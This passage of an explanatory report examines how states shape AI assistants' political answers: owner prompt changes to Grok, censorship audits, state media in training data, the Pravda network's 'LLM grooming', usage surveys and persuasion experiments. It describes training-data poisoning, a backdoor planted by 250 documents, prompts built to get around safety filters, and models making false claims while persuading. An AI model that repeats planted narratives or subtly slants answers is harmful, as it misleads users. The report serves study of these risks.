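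All three changes were crude enough for users to spot quickly. *The New York Times* compared Grok's answers under successive prompts and found a general shift to the right. That shift was much harder to notice, because a user who read one answer had nothing to compare it with. An owner, or a government that controlled the owner, could therefore expect a modest change across many answers to last longer than a blunt instruction about a single topic.

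### A court order in Turkey

On July 9, 2025, a criminal court in Ankara, Turkey, blocked access to some of Grok's posts. *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (Global Voices, 2025) cites a legal expert who put the number at about 50. The order covered particular content, though some outlets described it as a ban on Grok itself. Cyprus Mail (2025) reported that officials accused Grok of insulting Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Such insults can bring up to four years in prison.

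Blocking old posts doesn't change what the model will write next, and the Oversight Board's results show no sign that xAI trained Grok to avoid the subject. Eight months later, Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for flyers or ordinary limericks, including those about Turkey, and all 60 of its opinions on Turkish leaders and institutions were unfavourable. However, the Board used a developer connection and asked in English, so xAI may still have restricted the version that people in Turkey use on X.

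### How the design of an audit affects its results

The choice of questions can create or hide a difference in refusals. The models that refused more requests for flyers and limericks about repressive governments refused opinion questions at the same rate, 41%, for both groups of countries, so the Board would have found no difference if it had asked only for opinions. These models also refused more than 90% of requests involving violence for both groups.

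*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* also compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for the political requests, but with only eight models, this could easily have been chance. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

Auditors usually pick questions because they expect censorship, so the refusal rates they report are a poor guide to ordinary use. If, hypothetically, one in 500 ordinary questions were as sensitive as those on Pan and Xu's list, a 36% refusal rate would affect about one question in 1,400. But filters and models also refuse questions that no auditor would think to include. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

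Many audits also measure refusals, the kind of control that users are most likely to notice. Yang and colleagues found that a search for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of refusals but less than 5% of reframed answers. To find the other reframed answers, auditors have to decide what a faithful answer would contain. Yang and colleagues listed the expected facts for each image in advance, which makes their judgments easier to check but doesn't remove disagreement about framing.

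Audits measure assistants' answers, not what people believe after reading them. A user who gets a refusal might search elsewhere, give up or become suspicious of the government. Pan and Xu expect refusals and errors to matter least to politically informed people, who often ask sensitive questions just to test the system, and most to people looking for basic facts. This is plausible, but testing it requires studying users as well as models.

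## How state media enters the training data

American models give answers more favourable to the Chinese government when questioned in Chinese, although China doesn't control the companies that make them. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, trace this to the models' training data. A government that controls its country's media also shapes much of the web text in that country's language, and developers train their models on that text. Their evidence comes from six studies, five about China and one comparing 37 other countries.

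### Scripted articles in a training collection

The first study searched for state-coordinated media in CulturaX, a public collection of training text. CulturaX comes from Common Crawl, an archive of billions of web pages that many developers use. The study looked for two sets of Chinese articles. One had about 531,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and the other had about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. A CulturaX document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles.

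About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of CulturaX. The share was higher in documents that named political leaders or institutions, from 3.3% to 24% depending on the name. For documents about football and the weather, it was close to the average. The matching seems reliable, since two research assistants who checked pairs just above the threshold judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying.

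Most of these documents share text with state articles without being reprints of them. Often only a passage matches, and some of the overlap is standard official wording that has spread across the Chinese internet. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites. The sites with the most matches included a biotech company's website and one for reading novels. A developer who excluded every known government and news site would therefore keep most of the matching text.

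The researchers also report that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. This probably exaggerates the difference, because they identified state text by its wording but Wikipedia text by its web address, which misses copies on other sites. When they searched for both by wording, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

### Slogans that commercial models can finish

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so finding state text in CulturaX doesn't show that they used any. The second study looked for indirect evidence. Models memorise some of the text that appears often in their training data, so the researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models produced nearly the same ending.

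The models finished between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, such as the disclaimers that news sites print under articles. In one case, a model exactly completed a phrase that lists the "Four Consciousnesses", "Four Confidences" and "Two Upholds" of party doctrine.

The researchers found that state slogans have more varied continuations than the ordinary phrases do, so the slogans don't seem to be easier to guess. A model could still have learned a slogan from a foreign article that quoted it. If a model can complete a slogan, its answers don't necessarily favor the party that wrote it.

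### Adding state news to a model

The third study tested whether state text changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three collections:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from the state-controlled press, similar in topic, year and length, that it had not scripted;
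- ordinary Chinese web pages that did not match the state text.

Each version then received the same short post-training, mostly in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those from a model that had received only the post-training.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model to questions in Chinese almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democracy, while after 64,000 ordinary web pages it still called China an autocracy. However, the model trained on ordinary pages wrongly described Chinese local elections as fair and the electoral system as multi-party.

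The comparison with unscripted news is the most informative because both collections were in Chinese and covered similar subjects. It suggests that the government's own wording has an effect beyond that of the Chinese press's general tone. The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it also appeared in Japanese and, less strongly, in Korean, languages whose writing overlaps with Chinese.

The 80% figure can't be applied to commercial models. It measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. The researchers also trained the model on the scripted articles in one block at the end of its pretraining, when new text probably has the most influence. At the rate found in CulturaX, 6,400 matching documents would be scattered among about 390,000 Chinese ones (6,400/0.0164). The effect weakened when the researchers did the post-training in Chinese, as a company with many Chinese-speaking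 users might. Repeating the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 gave the same general result.

### The same question in two languages

If commercial models had absorbed state text in this way, their answers should favour the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers to hide the original language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable one. The research assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time on China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other subjects. When AI models did the judging on a larger set of questions, the figure for China ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus, with two GPT models in between.

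Chinese speakers may write more warmly about their country than foreigners do, even without government prompting, and this is probably part of the explanation. But asking in Chinese also made several models more favourable to Russia and North Korea, which patriotism doesn't obviously explain. There was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

The fifth study repeated the comparison with real people's questions. It used 822 prompts mentioning Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users shared in exchange for free access to GPT models. It also used 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers in Chinese were again more favourable to the Chinese side.

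In nearly half of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, users wanted the assistant to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work. In 30%, they wanted information or an opinion. Some of the slant may therefore end up in text that people pass on as their own.

### Countries with a language of their own

The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Each country's media therefore supply much of the text about its politics in that language. The researchers asked roughly 134 questions about each country's government, institutions and leaders, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more often the national-language answer was more favourable than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, the two answers differed little or the national-language answer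 was slightly more critical.

To check whether the models simply gave more flattering answers in languages they handle poorly, the researchers asked them about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern mostly disappeared.

This is still a correlation, and unfree countries differ from free ones in many ways. People in unfree countries may avoid criticising the government online because they fear arrest, which would also be state influence, though not through state media. The 70% rule leaves out Russia and every Arabic-speaking country, and only ten of the 37 countries fall into the two lowest categories of press freedom.

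Waight and colleagues concede that none of the six studies is decisive, but their case is strong because a sceptic needs a different explanation for each. Famous slogans could explain the second study but not the change in Llama's answers. Patriotic writers could explain the fourth, but they would also have to be more common wherever the press is less free. The largest gap is that nobody outside the companies can train a commercial model with and without the state text, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

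Most of the commercial models in the paper were out of date by the time it appeared. The researchers reran the work on newer ones and report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the findings "hold steady". GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern across 38 countries. They also tested ten newer models, including versions of Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, for memorised phrases. According to *Memorization Evidence*, they changed the instructions and allowed longer answers, so the new rates are not strictly comparable with the old.

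### Influence without intent

The researchers found no evidence that any government had tried to influence the models. Chinese officials presumably wrote their scripts for newspaper readers, and American developers collected the resulting articles because they were free on the web. The Chinese government didn't need any power over OpenAI or Anthropic for this to happen. The researchers also found signs of a similar effect in a smaller study of official vaccination schedules, so the mechanism is not limited to propaganda.

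Censorship strengthens the effect by removing competing text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) says that Russian-language web pages on some political topics mostly give the state's view because Russian law suppresses the alternatives, and it describes filtering training data for this reason. FDD (2026), an American think tank, points out that many Western news outlets charge readers and block AI companies' crawlers, while state media are free. This affects the web pages an assistant retrieves as well as its training data.

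### The Pravda network

Others seem to be trying to influence models on purpose. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) says they copy material from Russian state media and influencers instead of writing their own. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit for the misinformation tracking company NewsGuard, reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read them, and The Decoder reports fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one site. This has raised the suspicion that the network publishes for web crawlers, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually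 change worldwide AI".

NewsGuard tested ten assistants on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The assistants repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers and debunked them in 48%.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. Working from Britain and Switzerland in April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating them to collect 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support a false claim.

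They attribute the citations to data voids, topics on which credible sources have published little. No assistant cited Pravda when asked a widely covered question, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The citations came in answers to obscure questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. On such a topic, an assistant's search may find little except the false story.

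The detailed results suggest that even this isn't the whole explanation. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited a Pravda site. It may have learned the claims in training, taken them from other pages, or agreed with what the question implied. The results can't show which of these happened.

### Why the estimates differ

The two audits asked different kinds of questions. NewsGuard asked only about stories that Pravda had spread. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard designed some prompts to get around safety filters, published neither its full list of prompts nor its scoring rules, and counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own questions were neutral, and three of the 13 concerned claims that reputable media had already widely debunked. But 13 questions are very few, and repeating them doesn't broaden the study.

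Several audits from 2026 suggest that results depend heavily on the choice of questions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately used topics with little or no mainstream coverage. The think tank Demos tested claims from one Russian outlet under EU sanctions, in a study covered by InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026).

| Audit | What the questions covered | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
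|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 claims, some widely debunked | 5% |
| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | About 17% |
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories spread by Pravda | 33% |
| GDI | Topics with little mainstream coverage | About 70% |

None of these figures measures how often an ordinary user encounters Russian propaganda. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) comes closer to measuring this, using an automated system that can test models on a much larger scale. It found that leading assistants repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, especially when answering general questions about Ukraine. When the assistants did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. NewsGuard's 33% is therefore probably far too high as an estimate for everyday use, though it may be reasonable for someone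 who has already heard one of the false stories and asks about it.

Data voids and deliberate seeding are partly compatible explanations. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe sites until it fills a void. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately and doesn't seem to target neglected topics. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids by chance.

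Most of this evidence is about the pages that assistants retrieve, which they can cite without having trained on them. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four assistants about the 2026 Latvian election. Sources that a hostile state owned or influenced appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate did not rise as the election approached, so the paper attributes the problem mainly to how assistants choose sources. A provider can fix this relatively quickly by blocking a site, but text a model has already learned is much harder to remove.

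There is less evidence that Pravda has reached the training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found 37 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That would still be only 0.002% of a monthly crawl of two billion pages. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned these pages, because the large open-weight model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, predates most of them.

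Its tests on older propaganda had mixed results. Given the opening of a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about American "biolabs" in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. It reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. A Chinese operation mostly failed because its pages needed a browser to load the text, so the crawler saved them without it.

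DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. That experiment taught models to produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase, which is presumably much easier than changing their account of a war. But Pravda may also reach models through Wikipedia, which many developers use for training. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles.

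### Influence over assistants a state does not license

A government can therefore affect the answers of foreign assistants it has neither approved nor bought. Having more providers doesn't help much if they all train on the same web pages. A user in an unfree country who checks an approved assistant against a foreign one may get two answers that draw on the same state media.

The effect is likely to be largest in a language spoken mostly in one country, especially if little text exists in it. In CulturaX, 3.1 million matching documents make up 1.64% of the Chinese text. In a language with a million documents, 16,400 would make up the same share. Exiles and independent journalists can also change the mix of training data more easily when a language has little text, if they publish freely and crawlers can reach their sites.

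Later training can evidently outweigh, or even reverse, the effect one would expect from language alone. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four open-weight models that shared a base model but were trained further for different language communities. When asked in Russian about Russian wartime narratives, the model adapted for Ukrainians resisted them least, and the one adapted for Russians rejected them most strongly.

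Influence through training data is much weaker than control of the company. When Waight and colleagues compared the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek gave the answer more favourable to China on 99% of the questions. State media can make an American model's answers more favourable to a government, but the government can't use it to make the model refuse a question or change its answers overnight.

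Developers can filter out some of the state's text, but lists of propaganda sites won't catch most of it. In *SWARM* (2026), a collection of 2,183 search results in nine languages, most of the pages that support Russian narratives are not on blocklisted sites. CulturaX shows the same problem with Chinese narratives. Users can protect themselves to some extent by asking the same question in English, but this doesn't help people who speak only their national language.

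## Surveys of how far people rely on assistants

Slanted answers can change what a population believes only if many people ask assistants about politics and few of them check the answers elsewhere. An enormous number of people now use assistants, but there is much less evidence that they depend on them for political information.

### How many people use assistants

OpenAI counted more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about one person in seven worldwide. The figure was 900 million in February. More than 100 million users now pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Paying is better evidence of dependence than visiting once a week, though many people presumably pay for help with their work.

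The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). This can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's figure, which is weekly and so leaves out most people who open the app only once a month. Both companies reported their own figures, and a person with two accounts may count twice.

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) estimates that more than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used generative AI by the middle of 2026, as 王 (2026) reported in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*. CNNIC put the number at 515 million a year earlier and about 249 million at the end of 2024. It is a state body under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that approves the assistants. In the foreword to its *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), CNNIC thanks the industry ministry and the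 Communist Youth League for their guidance.

Commercial estimates suggest that the official figure is at least plausible. The research firm QuestMobile counted 546 million monthly users of standalone AI apps in September, as 김 (2026) reported in *[테크 차이나] 中 AI 시장, 실행력 중심으로 전환…AI 네이티브 앱 이용자 5억4600만명*. A rival firm counted 577 million a little earlier, according to 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 中 AI 앱 시장, 월간 사용자 5.77억명…동반·교육형 AI가 뜬다*. QuestMobile also counted 1.157 billion users of general AI assistants, apparently including those built into phones and other apps. China had only 1.125 billion internet users at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026), so the broader count probably includes some people twice and others who are barely aware that they have an assistant.

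An app's number of users is a poor guide to how much people use it. The table combines user numbers from TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026) with figures for September from QuestMobile's autumn report.

| App | Monthly users, first half of 2026 | Uses per user, September | Minutes per user, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 382 million | 72.0 | 132.5 |
| Qwen | 167 million | Under 20 | Not given |
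| DeepSeek | 130 million | 65.9 | 136.7 |
| All standalone AI apps | 499 million | 88.2 | 173.5 |

Qwen has more users than DeepSeek, but its users open it less than a third as often. The average user of these apps spends under six minutes a day in them, enough to read several answers. Doubao, the most popular, ranked only 16th among Chinese apps, according to 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026). The messaging app WeChat had 1.154 billion monthly users, and the video app Douyin had 1.029 billion.

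### What people use them for

In CNNIC's survey, 76% of users said they ask generative AI questions. Fewer use it to work on images or video (48%), text (38%), or work summaries, minutes and slides (33%), according to 郑 (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布*. The 76% could include questions on any subject, from health to politics, so it is only an upper limit on the share of users who ask about politics.

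Conversation logs record what people asked, so researchers don't have to rely on their memory. The best-known study of these logs is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues for OpenAI and the National Bureau of Economic Research. The researchers used AI models to classify a large sample of messages so that no person needed to read them. About 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something such as an email, and 11% did neither.

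About 29% of conversations were for practical guidance and 24% were for information, up from 14% a year earlier. The information category covers people and current events as well as products and recipes. Politics had no separate category, so even this study can't show how many people ask about it. The study also left out users who had refused to let OpenAI train on their conversations, and these users may ask the most sensitive questions.

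Political use of assistants may be considerable around an election. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed about 2,500 people in Britain for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) and estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had asked an assistant for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. The estimate relies on people's own accounts, and people probably ask the most political questions in an election week.

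### Assistants as a source of news

The best international evidence on the use of chatbots for news comes from a large online survey that the Reuters Institute at Oxford runs every year. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that the share of people who use a chatbot for news at least weekly rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026. Only 1% called AI their main source of news.

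In the youngest age group, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest, though use grew fastest among people aged 25 to 34. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and from southern and eastern Europe, where people already get more of their news through online platforms.

People who use chatbots for news tend to follow the news closely. Among people extremely interested in news, 19% use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those with little interest. Use is also higher at the political extremes (16% on the far left and 15% on the far right). These users probably see many other accounts of the same events, which should make a slanted answer easier to notice.

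They also use assistants for more than headlines. In 45 markets, 42% of them ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news, and a third ask whether a news source is reliable. This last use ranks especially high in Hong Kong and Turkey. It is sensible where the press is not free, but it would give an approved assistant unusual power, because the assistant could discredit an independent newspaper without saying anything about its stories.

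The 10% figure leaves out people who read AI summaries at the top of search pages, because the Reuters question was about standalone chatbots. AI Mode, a conversational version of Google Search, has more than 1 billion monthly users, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). Google restricts its AI summaries for breaking news but shows them for background questions, where slant may be harder to notice. People who ask an assistant a background question, such as who founded a banned party, may not think of this as getting news.

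For the scenario, the most important omission is mainland China, which the Reuters survey does not cover.

### Trust in assistants, news and governments

Worldwide, 37% of people trust most news most of the time, but only 20% trust news from AI chatbots. Among people who use chatbots for news, 44% trust that news, compared with 17% of everyone else. Using chatbots may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted the technology may have been more likely to use it. The Reuters Institute found that use depends much more closely on trust for chatbots than for social media, which people often open for other reasons.

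The public relations firm Edelman found in November 2025 that 87% of Chinese respondents and 32% of Americans said they trusted AI. The question was about AI in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of factory robots, for example, rather than assistants.

Americans have little trust in AI, but they also have little trust in the alternatives. In 2025, Gallup found that 28% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media, and the Pew Research Center found that 17% trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time. The survey questions differ too much for an exact ranking, but the results suggest that low trust in AI would not stop Americans from preferring it to a newspaper.

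Survey answers from China are harder to interpret because respondents may worry about who will see them. Carter, Carter and Schick measured this effect in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party. The researchers then used a list experiment, in which each person says only how many statements on a list are true for them. Half the people get a list with an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with it. Measured this way, support was between 50% and 70%.

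This is a measured example of what Kuran calls preference falsification. Trust in AI is a less dangerous subject than the Party, so the 87% figure is probably less inflated, but nobody seems to have tested it with a list experiment. Surveys of political use would be more distorted, since few people would admit to a stranger that they had asked Doubao about a banned protest.

Another official survey found that more than 90% of Chinese users choose a domestic model first (China Daily, 2025). This is weak evidence of trust because the leading American assistants are not legally available to most of them. Few people seem to get around the blocks. Writing about access to information on the 1989 protests, the advocacy group Human Rights in China notes that circumvention of the Great Firewall has been lower than many campaigners hoped (HRIC, 2026).

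### How concentrated use is

If most people use the same assistant, a government needs to influence only one company to reach them. In early 2026 OpenAI said that people spend four times as much time on ChatGPT as on all other AI apps combined, which would give it 80% of the total. It also said that people spend four times as much time on ChatGPT as on its largest rival. Both can be true only if people barely use any apps besides those two, so at least one figure is probably imprecise. Gemini has grown a great deal since then.

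Doubao has a similar lead in China. In the first half of 2026 it had 382 million users, 77% of everyone who used a standalone AI app. Multiplying users by minutes suggests that it has a little over half of all the time spent in such apps (382 million × 132.5 minutes, against 546 million × 173.5 minutes for all of them), if its number of users has not changed much since. Doubao's owner, ByteDance, also owns Douyin, one of the country's most popular sources of video.

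Many Chinese users have more than one assistant. The monthly user counts of Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek add up to 679 million, but only 499 million people used any standalone AI app. At least 90 million people (18%) therefore used more than one of the three, or 180 million if hardly anyone used all three. Comparable figures for other countries are scarce, but ChatGPT and Gemini now each have so many users that many people probably use both.

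These people may still not compare answers, since they might use DeepSeek for homework and Doubao for recipes. All three apps have also passed the same political tests.

### Whether users check the sources

In 27 markets, 4% of people told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. Much of this gap exists because only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news. Among those users, roughly 40% or slightly more say they always or often click through (4/9, though both numbers are rounded).

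This looks much better than the earlier estimate that people click about one in twenty of the links an assistant lists. Both can be true, because someone who opens one link in most conversations may still ignore nearly all the others. The Reuters Institute also warns that people may exaggerate how often they check.

Chatbot users are more likely than users of search engines or social media to click links to verify something. They might therefore check some slanted answers if those answers seem doubtful, but they would presumably check less when an answer presents the official account smoothly.

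Google's executives say that AI features in search send billions of clicks to websites every week. This shows little about how often people check the AI's answers, because the figure doesn't include the number of searches. It is also consistent with Agarwal and Sen's finding that AI summaries reduce clicks, since a company with enough searches can send billions of clicks even if only a small share of searches lead to one.

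### How close any population comes to the scenario

Outside China, no population in the Reuters survey seems close to getting most of what it knows through assistants. Roughly 5% of people in the 27 markets use a chatbot for news and do not regularly open the sources (9% minus 4%), and most of them also get news in other ways. The share who get political information through an assistant is higher, because people also read search summaries and ask questions they don't think of as news, but it would have to be many times higher to reach that point.

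In China, more than half the population uses generative AI, nearly all of them through approved services, and few have easy access to anything else. But far more people use WeChat and Douyin, and no published data show how many political questions people ask their assistants. If one user in twenty asked about politics in a given month, that would be 35 million people, or about 2.5% of the population.

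Relying only modestly on assistants also protects people less in China than it would in Britain, because the government that approves the assistants also controls most of the other media. The assistant may matter more there as a place to take doubts about the news than as a replacement for it. Experiments would have to test whether its answers can settle those doubts.

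## Experiments on persuasion and hidden slant

AI assistants can change people's political opinions when they argue openly with someone who has agreed to discuss the subject. A few slanted sentences slipped into everyday conversations have much less effect. The effect of an approved assistant would probably be between the two, because its users would raise political questions themselves but might not know that the answers were slanted.

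The experiments below randomly assigned people to different versions of an assistant or to a comparison group, so any difference in their opinions afterwards should come from the assistant or from chance. Most participants lived in Britain or the United States.

### Open argument

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. A control group had no such conversation.

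The most persuasive commercial model without extra training, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people almost 12 points towards its side on the rating scale. This doesn't mean that 12% of people changed sides. Talking to a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from one. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found that written messages also changed opinions, even on polarised subjects such as a carbon tax.

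The main purpose of the British study was to find out what makes a model more persuasive.

| Change to the model | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's new post-training of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
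| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Post-training and a well-chosen instruction raised persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in computing power did. Picking the best draft took the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A government without its own leading AI company could therefore still have a persuasive assistant.

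The models persuaded people mostly by giving them information. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Some techniques from psychology, such as framing an argument in terms of the user's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

More claims also meant more false ones. The March version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to use facts, and in 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests that a model that needs a huge number of facts eventually runs out of good ones. A government could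 therefore have its assistant use only true claims that favour it, which would leave fact-checkers with nothing to correct.

Voters in the US presidential election were harder to persuade. In a companion study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots campaign for one candidate or the other before three national elections. The 2,306 American participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that Trump supporters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, and Harris supporters 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. Science News instead gives about 2.3 points for Trump supporters and almost 4 for Harris supporters. Both report larger shifts, of about 10 points, among voters in Canada and Poland.

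Americans had presumably already heard most of the arguments about Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) adds that a chatbot had a double-digit effect on opinions about a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, which voters had probably thought about much less. Science News also reports that the American conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote.

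### AI against human experts

Governments have long employed skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether AI is more persuasive. The 6,923 participants did not know whether they were writing to a human or a machine. The human persuaders, the best of whom could win £1,000, included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid preparation.

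| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this coaching didn't make them significantly more persuasive.

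The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and delays, it only tied with the coached debaters.

The AI also did better when money was at stake. Compared with a control group, people who talked to it gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and people who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

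Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). If this is also true outside experiments, users' own judgment would be a weak defence against a slanted assistant.

### Personalisation

Many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) note that most scholars believe tailored messages work, although some doubt that people differ much in how they respond to the same argument. In their experiment, GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human opponents when it had personal information about the person it was debating, but not significantly more persuasive without it.

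Other experiments with AI have found little benefit from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* that GPT-4 messages tailored to the reader were not significantly more persuasive than generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In the British study, researchers told some models what the user thought about the issue and why, and gave others details such as age and party. The study was large enough to detect a gain of 0.4 points, and no method of personalisation added more than one point.

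A person's own assistant might have much more information about them, possibly from years of conversations, but none of these experiments tested that. The experiments also tested only tailored arguments. In the earlier theoretical example, the assistant instead varied how often each group received good or bad reports. That could be more powerful than changing the wording, but these results provide little evidence about it.

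### How long the effects last

Much of the effect of an open conversation disappears within a month. In the British study, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained by then. Vargiu and Nai put the remaining share in Lin's experiments at about a third.

The comparison with human experts has the longest follow-up. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers detected no remaining effect on donations after four and a half months.

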